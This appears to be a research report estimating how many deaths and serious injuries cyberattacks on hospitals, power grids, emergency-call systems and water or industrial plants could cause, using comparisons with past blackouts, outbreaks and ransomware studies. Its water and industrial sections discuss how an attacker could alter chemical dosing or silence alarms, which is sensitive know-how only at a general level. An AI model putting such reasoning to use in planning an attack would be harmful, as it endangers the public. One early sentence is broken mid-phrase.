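Both figures include deaths that would have happened without the blackout, such as those of drivers on icy roads and some people who froze outdoors. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* comes closer to isolating the effect of lost services. It compares changes in mortality at 231 nursing homes that lost power or water with changes at 943 that went through the same storm but lost neither. Losing either was associated with a 0.13% higher mortality rate (0.03% to 0.23%). This almost certainly means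 percentage points, which would be 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 residents. The risk could be higher for equally frail people living alone, who have no staff to move them or find blankets.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 affected more than 50 million people for about ten hours in mild weather. Two teams have estimated how many deaths it caused in Spain.

*Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitor, which compares registered deaths with a forecast. The study found 147 excess deaths over three days (95% confidence interval −35 to 330), with no excess on the day of the outage and about 84 extra deaths on each of the next two days. The researchers warned that the increase could be chance, because the monitor had recorded several similar rises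 in normal years. Of the 162 days they compared, 11 began a three-day period with a larger excess.

Konstantinoudis and Riou trained a model on daily deaths in 22 regions of Spain and Portugal since 2010, allowing for temperature, public holidays, season and Covid-19. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a 95% probability under their model that the true number is between 28 and 300. They found no clear excess in Portugal.

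The abstract gives the Spanish increase as 2.4%, which looks like an error. The national monitor expected 3,483 deaths in Spain over those three days, and 167 is 4.8% of that.

The second result looks firmer than the first, but the two teams analysed largely the same Spanish death records, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The second study also produced some results that a blackout can't easily explain. For example, deaths among Portuguese people aged 85 and over were 28 below the expected number on the day of the blackout, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. Chance or a flaw in the forecast can evidently move these figures by dozens of deaths.

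The excess in Spain had also largely disappeared by the end of the week, when the estimate was 72 deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. Konstantinoudis and Riou suggest that some very frail people died only a few days early, as some patients in the Medicare study may have done. Ordinary variation over the four extra days may also have hidden a real increase. The blackout probably killed more people than the eight to ten whom officials and newspapers identified, but the evidence is compatible with anywhere from a few dozen deaths to several hundred.

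### Comparing the tolls

Dividing each estimate by the population makes the effect of weather and duration easier to see.

| Blackout | Duration and weather | Excess deaths (95% interval, or published range for Texas) | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, August 2003 | Up to 29 hours, warm | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, February 2021 | Up to several days, far below freezing | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 (15 to 34) |
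| Spain, April 2025, García-García and colleagues | About 10 hours, mild | 147 (−35 to 330) | 3 (−1 to 7) |
| Spain, April 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | About 10 hours, mild | 167 (28 to 300) | 4 (1 to 7) |
| Portugal, April 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | About 10 hours, mild | 6 (−65 to 73) | 1 (−7 to 7) |

The Texas rate divides deaths from the whole storm by everyone in the state, including people who never lost power, so it doesn't isolate the danger of a blackout. The Portuguese result is only weakly contradictory, because Portugal has so few people that a rate as high as Spain's would have added only about 40 deaths, well within the study's margin of error.

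No deaths were recorded in Ukraine, where the 2015 attack cut off 225,000 customers, or perhaps half a million people. At New York's rate, five or six of them would have died, and at Spain's rate about two. The outage was shorter than those in New York and Spain, so the true number was probably lower and may have been zero. Nobody could have detected so few extra deaths statistically, because about 20 people die on a normal day in a Ukrainian population of that size. The lack of recorded deaths is therefore good evidence that the attack did not kill many people, but weak evidence about whether it killed one or two.

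All these estimates cover deaths only, and there are no comparable figures for serious injuries.

### How an attack would differ

Cyberattacks differ from these blackouts in ways that make them less deadly. The Ukrainian attacks left most equipment intact, so staff could restore power within hours, whereas Texas had to wait for frozen plants to recover. The attacks also cut power to much smaller areas. When one district loses power, residents can stay with relatives across town and ambulances can come from neighboring districts, which is much harder when all of New York has lost power. Applying New York's death rate to a small outage could therefore overstate the number of deaths.

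Other differences could make a cyberattack deadlier. Attackers can choose when to strike, and the four attacks in the first table all came in December or January. They can also damage the computers that operators need to restart the grid, or attack again during the repairs. Operators in Spain and Portugal did not have to fight an intruder while restoring power. An attack would also come without warning. According to *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, Houston's residents heard about the cold four days before the storm arrived, which gave them time to buy food and blankets or leave.

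The analogy is therefore most useful for understanding how an outage leads to deaths. If hackers cut power to a large city for a day, its residents would face much the same dangers as New Yorkers did in 2003. The blackout studies provide no evidence of how likely hackers are to succeed in doing that.

### Failed emergency calls

People can also die when an emergency call does not connect. Attackers have disrupted emergency call centres. In March 2018, for example, ransomware disabled Baltimore's automated dispatch system for about 17 hours, but calls still came through and staff passed the details on by hand. The best-documented recent deaths from failed emergency calls followed an accident, not an attack.

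Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked many calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, in three states and the Northern Territory. The failure lasted about 14 hours. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that it may have affected 605 calls, 455 of which appear never to have connected.

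The number of deaths linked to the outage fell as investigators learned more. AAP's *Fourth death during Optus triple zero outage confirmed* reported four: an eight-week-old baby, a 68-year-old woman, a 74-year-old man and another person in Western Australia. iTnews' *Optus' Triple Zero failure "unlikely" to have contributed to baby's death* reported that police soon said the outage was unlikely to have contributed to the baby's death, because a relative had reached Triple Zero on another phone in the house. A senior official told the Senate that the figure was three (Chisholm, *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). By December, Optus said police linked only two deaths to the failure, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*.

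Two deaths among 455 failed calls is about one in 230, but the true rate could be lower or higher. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, and they could find that an ambulance would not have saved either person. Other deaths could have been missed, because someone who lived alone might have tried to call and died without a witness. Phone records can show that the person called, but not whether help would have come in time.

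An Australian phone should switch to another company's network when its own can't carry an emergency call. Only 66 callers got through this way. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the failure for Optus, found that switching could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which callers heard only silence, and many presumably hung up.

Optus was also slow to understand the scale of the failure. Chisholm told the Senate that Optus first informed his department at 2:45 pm and said seven minutes later that the problem was fixed and had affected up to ten calls. After an earlier outage, in November 2023, Optus first reported 229 failed emergency calls and later raised the figure to at least 2,697, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. In a Telstra outage in 2026, 604 emergency calls hit an error, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*,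 a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. Some of those callers may have got through on another attempt.

An attack could be worse than the Optus failure if it hit the central service that answers emergency calls for every phone company, because switching networks or borrowing a neighbour's phone would not help. But a failure on that scale would be obvious within minutes, and the authorities could broadcast alternative numbers or direct people to police and fire stations. A partial failure like Optus's can last longer because most phones seem to work normally, and people discover the fault only when they are already in an emergency.

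## Attacks on water systems, industrial plants and devices

No known cyberattack on a water system or an industrial plant has killed anyone. Hackers have stopped pumps, opened a dam and planted malware in a system designed to prevent explosions, but these attacks injured no one. Accidents at water plants and refineries give a better idea of how many casualties are possible.

### From a changed setting to a poisoned customer

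An attack on a water supply could hurt people by contaminating the water or stopping its delivery. Treatment plants add small amounts of chemicals, such as chlorine to kill germs and sodium hydroxide (lye) to make water less acidic. An attacker who controls the dosing could add enough of a chemical to poison people, or cut the chlorine so that germs survive. Cutting the chlorine may be more dangerous, because people can smell water with far too much chlorine but can't smell or taste most germs.

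Losing the water supply is less dangerous at first, since most households can manage on bottled water for a few days. Hospitals need much more, for dialysis and cleaning instruments, and firefighters need working hydrants. A failed pump can also lead to contamination, because pressure in the pipes normally keeps dirty water out. When the pressure drops, untreated groundwater could seep in, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities therefore often tell customers to boil their water after a pump fails, even if nobody has tampered with the treatment chemicals.

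Pump capacity and dilution help protect customers from an overdose. Suppose a plant normally adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and its dosing pump can deliver at most five times that. Even if an attacker changed the setting to a thousand times the normal dose, the water would contain only 10 milligrams per litre. That is well above the American limit of 4 and would smell strongly of bleach, but it is very unlikely to kill anyone. Clean water already in the tanks and pipes would lower the concentration further. A plant with an oversized pump has less protection.

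Sensors sound an alarm if the water's chemistry changes too much, but an intruder may be able to silence them. Hackers linked to Iran have already disabled shutdown and alarm functions, "allowing systems to enter unsafe conditions without notifying operators", according to FBI, CISA and other agencies' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), as quoted in Security Affairs' *Iran-Linked Actors Breach Are Targeting US Water and Energy Control Systems*. The agencies' report, updated on 22 July, covers attacks on several industries.

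Staff can also test samples by hand, which doesn't depend on the plant's computers. A chlorine test takes minutes, but tests for germs usually take about a day, so people may drink the water before the results arrive. Finally, operators on site can often disconnect the computers and run pumps and valves by hand.

All of these safeguards can fail at once. In May 1992, a water system in the village of Hooper Bay, Alaska, delivered a massive overdose of fluoride. Bradford Gessner and colleagues estimated in 1994 that it poisoned 296 people, one of whom died. They blamed an unreliable control system and a failure to monitor the fluoride level and respond to high readings, among other faults. A hacker could conceivably cause the same failures. But a village system with one or two operators serves few people, and a city plant that serves a million usually has more staff and better monitoring.

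### Water attacks before 2026

The clearest reported attempt to poison a water supply was in Israel in April 2020. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* describes it as an Iranian attempt to raise chlorine levels. An unnamed intelligence official told the Financial Times that hundreds of people could have fallen ill. The excess chlorine could also have shut off the pumps automatically, the official said, leaving tens of thousands of people without water in a heatwave. Neither happened, and without published technical evidence it is hard to tell how close the hackers came.

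The best-known case, at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack. On 5 February 2021, an operator there saw the setting for lye jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100 and immediately reversed the change. Officials blamed a hacker but said the public had never been in danger. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2021), city manager Al Braithwaite said alarms would have alerted staff if nobody had noticed the change. ABC News (2021) reported that the altered water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply.

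Two years later, Braithwaite called the incident a "non-event" caused by an overzealous employee, according to CyberScoop. He said the FBI had concluded after a four-month investigation that the attack "didn't happen", ABC Action News reported. The FBI itself was more cautious, saying it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. An attentive operator was enough to correct the setting, whoever changed it. Oldsmar should not count as an established attack, although investigators can fail to confirm a real intrusion.

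On 25 November 2023, hackers attacked the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water line, according to Secureworks' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the attack caused no major disruption. The hackers called themselves CyberAv3ngers, and a joint advisory by the FBI and other agencies linked them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They targeted one Israeli brand of controller in several states and countries and left an anti-Israel message on the screens.

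In January 2024, hackers made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people. Staff took manual control after 30 to 45 minutes, and the town kept its water supply. A pro-Russian group posted a video of the intrusion, and Mandiant later linked the group to Russian military intelligence.

On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone stopped the flow. The head of Norway's security police blamed Russian hackers, according to ArcticToday. The release, 7.2 million litres in total, did not endanger the surrounding area, SecurityWeek reported. According to Water Power Magazine, water levels were well below flood capacity and the dam mainly serves fish farms. The same access could have been much more dangerous at a large dam with people on the riverbank below.

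Insiders can cause longer-lasting damage because they know the equipment. ProPublica cites a former wastewater contractor in Queensland, Australia, who repeatedly interfered with sewage pumps in 2000 and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. The sewage killed fish and other wildlife, but no one reported a human death.

### The American water attacks of July 2026

In late July 2026, hackers disrupted more American water systems at once than in any previous known attack. The FBI and EPA reported on 30 July that the attacks had affected utilities in at least seven states within days. By 6 August, at least 12 states had been affected, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan and three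 in Georgia.

The federal cybersecurity agency CISA later said that hackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems over the whole of July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). This does not mean that 100 towns lost water.

The disruption in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, was typical. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, reports that an operator arrived on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump stopped. The town asked residents to save water and drew on a storage tank for the couple of hours it took workers to gain manual control of the pump. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly told residents to boil their water.

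Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for longer because the hackers had changed passwords and network addresses, locking operators out of the controllers, according to CISA (2026). The effects on a utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. CSIS credits manual control and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination, although the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding.

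Officials found no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. Doctors would have noticed a mass poisoning, but they might not have noticed a few extra stomach infections in a town like Braham.

CSIS thinks Iran was probably responsible and says CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, but McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no known Iranian group had claimed them. Both describe easy targets, including controllers open to the internet with their default passwords unchanged. That supports CSIS's view that the attackers wanted to frighten Americans and took whatever access they could get. A group that wanted to poison a city would probably have chosen fewer, larger targets and prepared for longer.

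The FBI and EPA also noticed that several victims had similar networks installed by outside contractors, which may have let the hackers repeat the same attack. Under the state laws, a court might still treat each town's break-in as a separate incident and not add their casualties together.

Geller (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, that the hackers' expanded capabilities had made researchers more concerned about them.

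### Milwaukee and Walkerton

In spring 1993, one of Milwaukee's two treatment plants failed to filter out *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea and resists chlorine. William Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated in 1994 that 403,000 people fell ill. More than 4,000 were hospitalised. The city told residents to boil their water on 7 April, about two weeks after the plant's water started to turn cloudy. By then, many hospital staff, teachers and students were off sick.

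Neil Hoxie and colleagues later found 54 death certificates that listed the infection as a cause in roughly the two years after the outbreak, compared with four in the two years before. AIDS was the underlying cause of about 85% of the 54 deaths. Effective HIV treatment did not yet exist, so the same outbreak today would probably kill fewer people. But hospital admissions alone could far exceed 50 casualties if a court counted them as serious injuries.

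Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 5,000 people, had a smaller but proportionally deadlier outbreak in May 2000. Heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well, and the water had too little chlorine to kill them. About 2,300 people fell ill, 65 were hospitalized, 27 developed a serious kidney complication and seven died. The deaths and kidney cases add up to at most 34 casualties, but including every hospital patient brings the total above 50.

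Health officials warned Walkerton's residents on 21 May, about nine days after the contamination began. The utility's staff had falsified chlorine records for years, and its manager hid test results showing contamination. Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the public inquiry, concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness would have prevented the outbreak. He also found that if the manager had disclosed the results promptly, an earlier warning would have kept 300 to 400 people from falling ill.

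Hackers could imitate part of the Walkerton failure by reducing the chlorine and making the screens show normal readings. They couldn't put the bacteria in the well, so they would need to attack when the water was already contaminated, or keep up the deception until it was. A nine-day deception is also harder to sustain if staff test the water by hand every day. Both outbreaks are therefore evidence of how many people bad water can hurt, but they are little help in estimating how often a hacker could cause such a disaster.

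### Safety systems in industrial plants

A chemical plant usually has two sets of computers. The control system keeps temperatures, pressures and liquid levels in their normal range. The safety system has its own sensors and acts only when a reading reaches a dangerous level, by shutting off the fuel, opening a relief valve or stopping the process. For example, if the control system lets the pressure in a tank rise too far, the safety system should act before the tank bursts.

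A plant with a disabled safety system may run normally for months, but the next fault could become a disaster, such as an explosion, because nothing would stop it. An attacker who also had access to the control system could cause that fault.

In 2017, hackers planted malware known as Triton in the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. A flaw in the malware triggered faults that made the safety system shut the plant down twice, in June and August. The August shutdown led investigators to the malware. Nobody was hurt, but luck played a large part, because malware without the flaw could have gone unnoticed.

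American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute. According to the indictment, the malware was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, which would have enabled the hackers to injure people nearby. The indictment has not been tested at trial, and being able to injure people does not prove that the hackers planned to. They might have wanted the access for a future conflict. Still, it is hard to think of a harmless reason to tamper with equipment that exists only to prevent accidents.

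Faulty instruments contributed to the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling and a backup alarm didn't sound. If 36 of the injuries were serious, deaths and serious injuries totaled 51. The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people at a pesticide plant where several safety systems were out of service, but the plant was also badly run and surrounded by crowded housing.

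In its annual report for 2014, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said that a cyberattack on a steel mill had left operators unable to shut down a blast furnace properly and caused "massive damage". The agency did not name the mill, give a date or mention any injuries, and nobody has independently confirmed the account.

A later case in Iran has more public evidence. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow posted video that appeared to show molten steel spilling and starting a fire at a steelworks. The group said it had taken care to avoid hurting people. The video is consistent with this, since it shows workers leaving the area shortly before the spill, but a group that didn't take such care could have started the fire while the workers were still there.

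### Medical devices and vehicles

Researchers have shown that they can interfere with insulin pumps, pacemakers and cars, but there appears to be no confirmed death from a malicious hack of any of them. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers with a flaw that could let someone nearby change their settings or drain their batteries. The agency knew of no patient who had been harmed. An attacker who has to be near each victim would struggle to hurt more than 50 people in a single incident.

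A cyberattack on cars could harm many people at once. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep through its mobile internet connection and cut its engine power on a motorway, with the consent of the journalist driving it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A criminal who found such a flaw first could in principle affect thousands of moving cars, but an attack that worked on one test car might not work reliably on all of them.

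### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed at least 37 people and injured about 3,000. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later acknowledged approving the pager operation.

Most analysts class the pager operation against Hezbollah as sabotage with explosives rather than as a cyberattack, even though a radio message set off the pagers. Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them, so they did not need to break into anyone's computers. A hacker could not cause similar explosions by sending messages to ordinary pagers, because a normal battery may catch fire but does not contain a high explosive.

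## Whether a single cyberattack could reach 50 casualties

A single attack on a large hospital chain could plausibly cause more than 50 deaths, and one may already have done so. A power cut caused by hackers could too, but it would have to affect far more people or last far longer than any they are known to have caused. Both conclusions depend heavily on whether statistical deaths count and whether anyone adds up the injuries.

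This kind of arithmetic doesn't work well for water poisoning or industrial explosions, because an attack on one site could cause hundreds of casualties or none, and there is no typical death rate to scale up.

### The basic calculation for hospitals

By a widely quoted estimate, 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals caused 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That is 0.6 to 0.9 deaths per attack, or 0.26 to 0.41 per hospital. At the per-hospital rates, a single attack would have to hit 125 to 198 hospitals at once to cause 51 deaths.

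That estimate is out of date, so it is better to start again from the larger published effects:

*deaths = hospitals hit × patients in each × rise in the chance of dying*

With about 33.4 Medicare patients per hospital and a rise of 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, this gives 0.42 to 0.47 deaths per hospital. The calculation makes four assumptions:

1. The hospitals are as large as the average attacked hospital in the study.
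2. The rise in the chance of dying is the same however many hospitals the attack hits.
3. All the extra deaths in hospital are people who would otherwise have lived longer.
4. The attack kills nobody except traditional Medicare patients who were already in hospital when it began.

| Hospitals hit | Deaths at the older rate | Deaths at the published rate | Deaths allowing for the margin of error |
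|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (largest attack in the study) | 6 to 9 | 9 to 10 | 3 to 17 |
| 70 | 18 to 29 | 30 to 33 | 10 to 53 |
| 140 | 36 to 58 | 59 to 66 | 19 to 107 |
| Number needed for 51 deaths | 125 to 198 | 109 to 121 | 67 to 373 |

The last column uses the lowest and highest ends of the two published confidence intervals. The range is so wide that an attack on 140 hospitals could cause well under 51 deaths or twice that many, even if all four assumptions hold.

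The second assumption has some support. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the estimated effect fell only slightly, so patients in large attacks don't seem to have fared very differently from the rest. But no one has tested this for attacks on more than 22 hospitals.

### Have attacks that large happened?

Ransomware hit Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, on 8 May 2024. Healthcare Dive (2024) reported that the chain then had 140 hospitals in 19 states and Washington, D.C. That November, Ascension's president, Eduardo Conrado, told the UN Security Council that it had 120 (*9779th meeting*, 2024). The difference is probably due to hospitals the chain sold or transferred in between.

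Conrado described an outage that affected the whole chain. Staff could not open electronic records, and runners carried printed scans to surgeons in operating rooms. It took 37 days to restore all the records and bring the last hospitals back online. Some hospitals were affected worse than others, though, since only "several" diverted ambulances.

The attack seems to have been more disruptive than the average one in the Medicare study. Ascension's patient volumes were 8–12% lower in May and June, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ascension's spring ransomware attack stunts FY24 financial recovery*. That is a loss equal to five to seven days of normal volume. In the study, volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. If it recovered steadily, a hospital lost only about two days of normal volume in the average attack.

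The table's estimate of 59 to 66 Medicare deaths is therefore a reasonable starting point for Ascension. There appears to be no published estimate of how many patients actually died because of the attack. (Conrado also said Ascension had spent about $130 million on its response and lost $900 million in revenue. That is just over $1 billion, but most of it is lost revenue, which may not count as property damage.)

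The ransomware attack on CommonSpirit Health in October 2022 was smaller than the chain's size suggests. CommonSpirit had 142 hospitals a year later, but its *CommonSpirit Update* (2022) said the attack affected only some facilities and had no impact on patient care systems at Dignity Health, Centura Health and two other parts of the organisation.

No public list shows which CommonSpirit hospitals lost their systems. Healthcare Dive reported that the attack might have affected more than 100 current and former facilities in 13 states, and that the chain took over a month to return to normal. But that count covers facilities whose data the hackers may have copied, including clinics and businesses that CommonSpirit no longer owned. About 70 of the places named in Becker's Hospital Review's *CommonSpirit* are hospitals. If all 70 had an outage, the basic calculation gives 30 to 33 deaths. The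 number of hospitals that had an outage could be higher or lower, since hackers can copy a hospital's data without disabling its systems, and the reverse.

An attacker could also reach many hospitals through a shared supplier. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disrupted more than 750 American hospitals. If ransomware spread the same way and had its usual effect at only 150 hospitals, it would cause 64 to 70 deaths among Medicare patients. The CrowdStrike outage itself was probably much less deadly, because a bad update is easier to undo than ransomware.

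### Other patients, severity and duration

The basic calculation leaves out most of the people an attack could hurt. CommonSpirit Health's *Unaudited Quarterly Report* (2023) gives 968,500 days of inpatient care over three months, or about 74 patients per hospital on an average day. If Ascension's hospitals were similar, each would have had about 41 inpatients besides its 33 traditional Medicare patients.

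Some of those 41 would have been older people in Medicare's private plans, who are probably about as vulnerable as the patients in the study. Others would have been women giving birth, who are much less likely to die. If the effect on the whole group is half as large, that adds 36 to 40 deaths across 140 hospitals.

Patients who arrive after the attack starts can die too. A working paper by Neprash and colleagues found that mortality was 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points higher among Medicare patients admitted during the first week. An average attacked hospital normally admits about 64 such patients a week. With a fifth of them going elsewhere, 140 hospitals would have 31 to 39 extra deaths in this group. These additional deaths are less certain because hospitals choose which patients to turn away during an attack.

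Nobody has measured whether the danger to new patients continues after the first week. If it stayed at the first week's level for all 37 days of an outage like Ascension's, the extra deaths among new Medicare patients would reach 183 to 230. That seems too high, since staff get used to working on paper and some systems come back early. If the danger instead fell steadily to zero over the 37 days, the total would be half that.

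| Change to the calculation for 140 hospitals | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 59 to 66 |
| Use the working paper's effect for severe attacks | 60 to 88 in total |
| Include other patients already in hospital, at half the effect | Adds 36 to 40 |
| Include new Medicare patients, first week only | Adds 31 to 39 |
| Include new Medicare patients, danger fading over 37 days | Adds 92 to 115 |
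| Assume half the extra hospital deaths would have happened elsewhere that day | Subtracts 30 to 33 |

In the working paper, severe attacks were about one and a half times as deadly as the average attack. The working paper also found a smaller effect for all attacks than the published version did, so comparing its severe-attack figures with the published figures for all attacks understates the difference severity makes. Applying the working paper's ratio to the published effects would give about 90 to 110 deaths.

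The last row matters most to readers who doubt that ransomware kills many people. The working paper did not find a clear rise in deaths within 30 days, so some of the patients counted as extra hospital deaths may otherwise have died elsewhere. If that is true of half of them, the basic estimate for 140 hospitals falls to about 30 deaths. Including the other patients, with the effect similarly reduced, and the first week's new arrivals would still bring the total to roughly 80 to 90, if the attack caused all the extra deaths among the new arrivals.

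The Ascension attack may well have caused more than 50 deaths. Including the omitted patients would raise the estimate by more than correcting the most likely errors would lower it. But if the true effect is at the lower end of the study's margin of error, even a fairly generous count would be below 50.

### How large a power cut?

Published death rates from past blackouts give the number of people who would have to lose power for 51 to die. This assumes that a blackout caused by a cyberattack would have the same death rate as the past blackout it resembles.

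| Blackout used as the model | Excess deaths per million people | People needed for 51 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Spain 2025: about 10 hours, mild | 3 to 4 | 13 to 17 million |
| New York City 2003: up to 29 hours, warm | 11 | 4.6 million |
| Texas 2021: up to several days, freezing | 24 | 2.1 million |
| Texas 2021, counting only people who lost power | 58 | 0.9 million |

The rate in the last row, 58 deaths per million people, depends on the assumptions that 2.7 people lived in each of the 4.5 million Texan homes without power and that all 702 excess deaths were among those residents. The storm would have killed some of those 702 people even without the blackout, so the rate is too high for the blackout alone.

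The blackouts in New York and Spain happened to have similar death rates, about 0.3 to 0.4 deaths per million people per hour. At that rate, 51 deaths would require a blackout of 26 to 34 hours in a city of five million, or five to seven days in a city of one million. This estimate is crude because it relies on two blackouts and assumes that deaths rise in proportion to a blackout's length. It probably overstates the danger of short outages and understates that of long ones.

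The hourly rate implies about one death from the 2015 attack in Ukraine, so the attack would have had to be around 50 times larger to cause 50 deaths. In Lviv, if 100 people lived in each of the 600 buildings that lost heat, the Texas rates imply between one and four deaths, though residents there still had electricity.

The December 2025 cyberattack on a large Polish heating plant, which served nearly half a million customers, is more worrying. If we count two people per customer and assume the heat had failed for several days, the Texas rates give 24 to 58 deaths. It is unclear whether the attackers could have caused such a long failure.

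These rates could also be too high, given how uncertain the Spanish estimates are. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite smaller New York outages between 2002 and 2014, after which deaths rose by 2–6% for one to three days. In a population of a million, with about 24 deaths on a normal day, even a 6% rise lasting three days would mean only about four extra deaths in total.

### What the counting rules change

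Counting serious injuries could reduce the number of deaths needed to reach the threshold more than any other choice. If an attack seriously injures *k* people for every person it kills, it reaches 51 casualties with 51 ÷ (1 + *k*) deaths.

| Serious injuries per death | Deaths needed | Hospitals needed, at 0.45 deaths each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | About 115 |
| 1 | 26 | About 57 |
| 4 | 11 | About 23 |
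| 16 | 3 | About 7 |

If there were four serious injuries for every death, the 22-hospital attack in the Medicare study would have come very close to the threshold. A blackout with New York's death rate would reach the threshold by affecting just under a million people, instead of 4.6 million.

The true ratio of serious injuries to deaths is unknown. The figure of 16 comes from the Synnovis attack in London, where reviewers recorded up to 16 cases of severe or moderate harm and one death. That figure is probably too high, because many cases of moderate harm would not be serious injuries and reviewers may have missed deaths. Counting only the two severe cases gives a ratio of two to one.

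*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* collected 316 examples of harm, 132 from 59 published studies and the rest from Reddit posts. The studies measured such different things that the researchers could not combine them into one estimate, so the review also leaves open whether a single cyberattack could reach 50 casualties.

Casualty counts leave out near misses. KFF Health News reported that during the Ascension attack, a nurse with two decades' experience in a neonatal intensive care unit nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper record was confusing. He noticed in time, but the same mistake on another ward could have caused a casualty.

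Whether an event counts as a catastrophe can depend entirely on whether a court requires identified deaths or accepts statistical estimates. In the Spanish and Portuguese blackout, which was not an attack, officials and newspapers identified eight to ten deaths, far below the threshold. The two central statistical estimates for Spain alone are about three times the threshold.

If a rule counted only deaths individually traced to the attack, it would be almost impossible to show that an attack on hospitals had killed 51 people. Investigators would have to examine thousands of deaths across a hospital chain and trace 51 of them to missing records or late tests. The London health service spent a year investigating a much smaller attack and confirmed one death.

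How a law defines an incident matters just as much. The 74 attacks from 2016 to 2021 may together have killed more than 50 people, although no single one is known to have done so. A gang would have to carry out 50 to 55 attacks of average size to cause 51 deaths among Medicare patients, and those deaths would meet the threshold only if all the attacks counted as one incident.

At the other extreme, each hospital could count as a separate incident, even when one break-in disables a whole chain. No hospital attack could then realistically reach 51 deaths, because at the published rate a single hospital would need 3,600 to 4,000 patients in its beds when the attack began, and CommonSpirit's hospitals average 74.

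### Why 51 extra deaths could go unnoticed

The average attacked hospital has about 3,334 Medicare admissions a year, and 3.1% of those patients die in hospital, or about two a week. If an attack caused 51 extra deaths across 140 such hospitals in one week, each hospital would average about a third of a death more than usual.

No hospital could have detected the increase in deaths from its own numbers. In an ordinary week, about 45 of the 140 hospitals would have three or more Medicare deaths by chance alone. In the week of the attack, about 58 would, and a doctor at one of them could not tell whether her hospital was one of the extra 13.

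Extra deaths would be easier to detect in the combined count for all 140 hospitals, which would normally be about 277 Medicare deaths a week. If deaths are independent of each other, that count would typically vary by about its square root, 17, and stay within 33 of the average in 95% of weeks, so an extra 51 deaths would stand out.

But deaths are not independent. Flu and cold weather raise them at many hospitals together, and nobody knows the expected number exactly. For the Spanish blackout, Spain's mortality monitor gave a baseline of 3,483 expected deaths over three days, so chance alone would give a margin of about 116 either way. García-García and colleagues reported a margin of about 183, or 1.6 times as wide. Widening the hospital margin by the same factor takes it from 33 to 52, so 51 extra deaths would fall just within it.

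Extra deaths are harder to detect in a longer outage. If the same 51 deaths were spread over 37 days, they would come on top of about 1,470 expected deaths. The margin for chance variation alone would be 75 deaths, and the wider margin would be 119, so a simple count would almost certainly not reveal them.

| Period over which 51 extra deaths occur at 140 hospitals | Expected Medicare deaths | 95% margin from chance alone | Margin widened as in Spain |
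|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 277 | ±33 | ±52 |
| 37 days | 1,470 | ±75 | ±119 |

A study with the same design as the Medicare one would do better. Across 140 hospitals, it would cover about 4,700 patients who were in hospital when the attack began. If its precision per patient matched the published study's, the standard error would be about 22 deaths. If the attack killed 51 of these patients, the study might then estimate 51 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 94.

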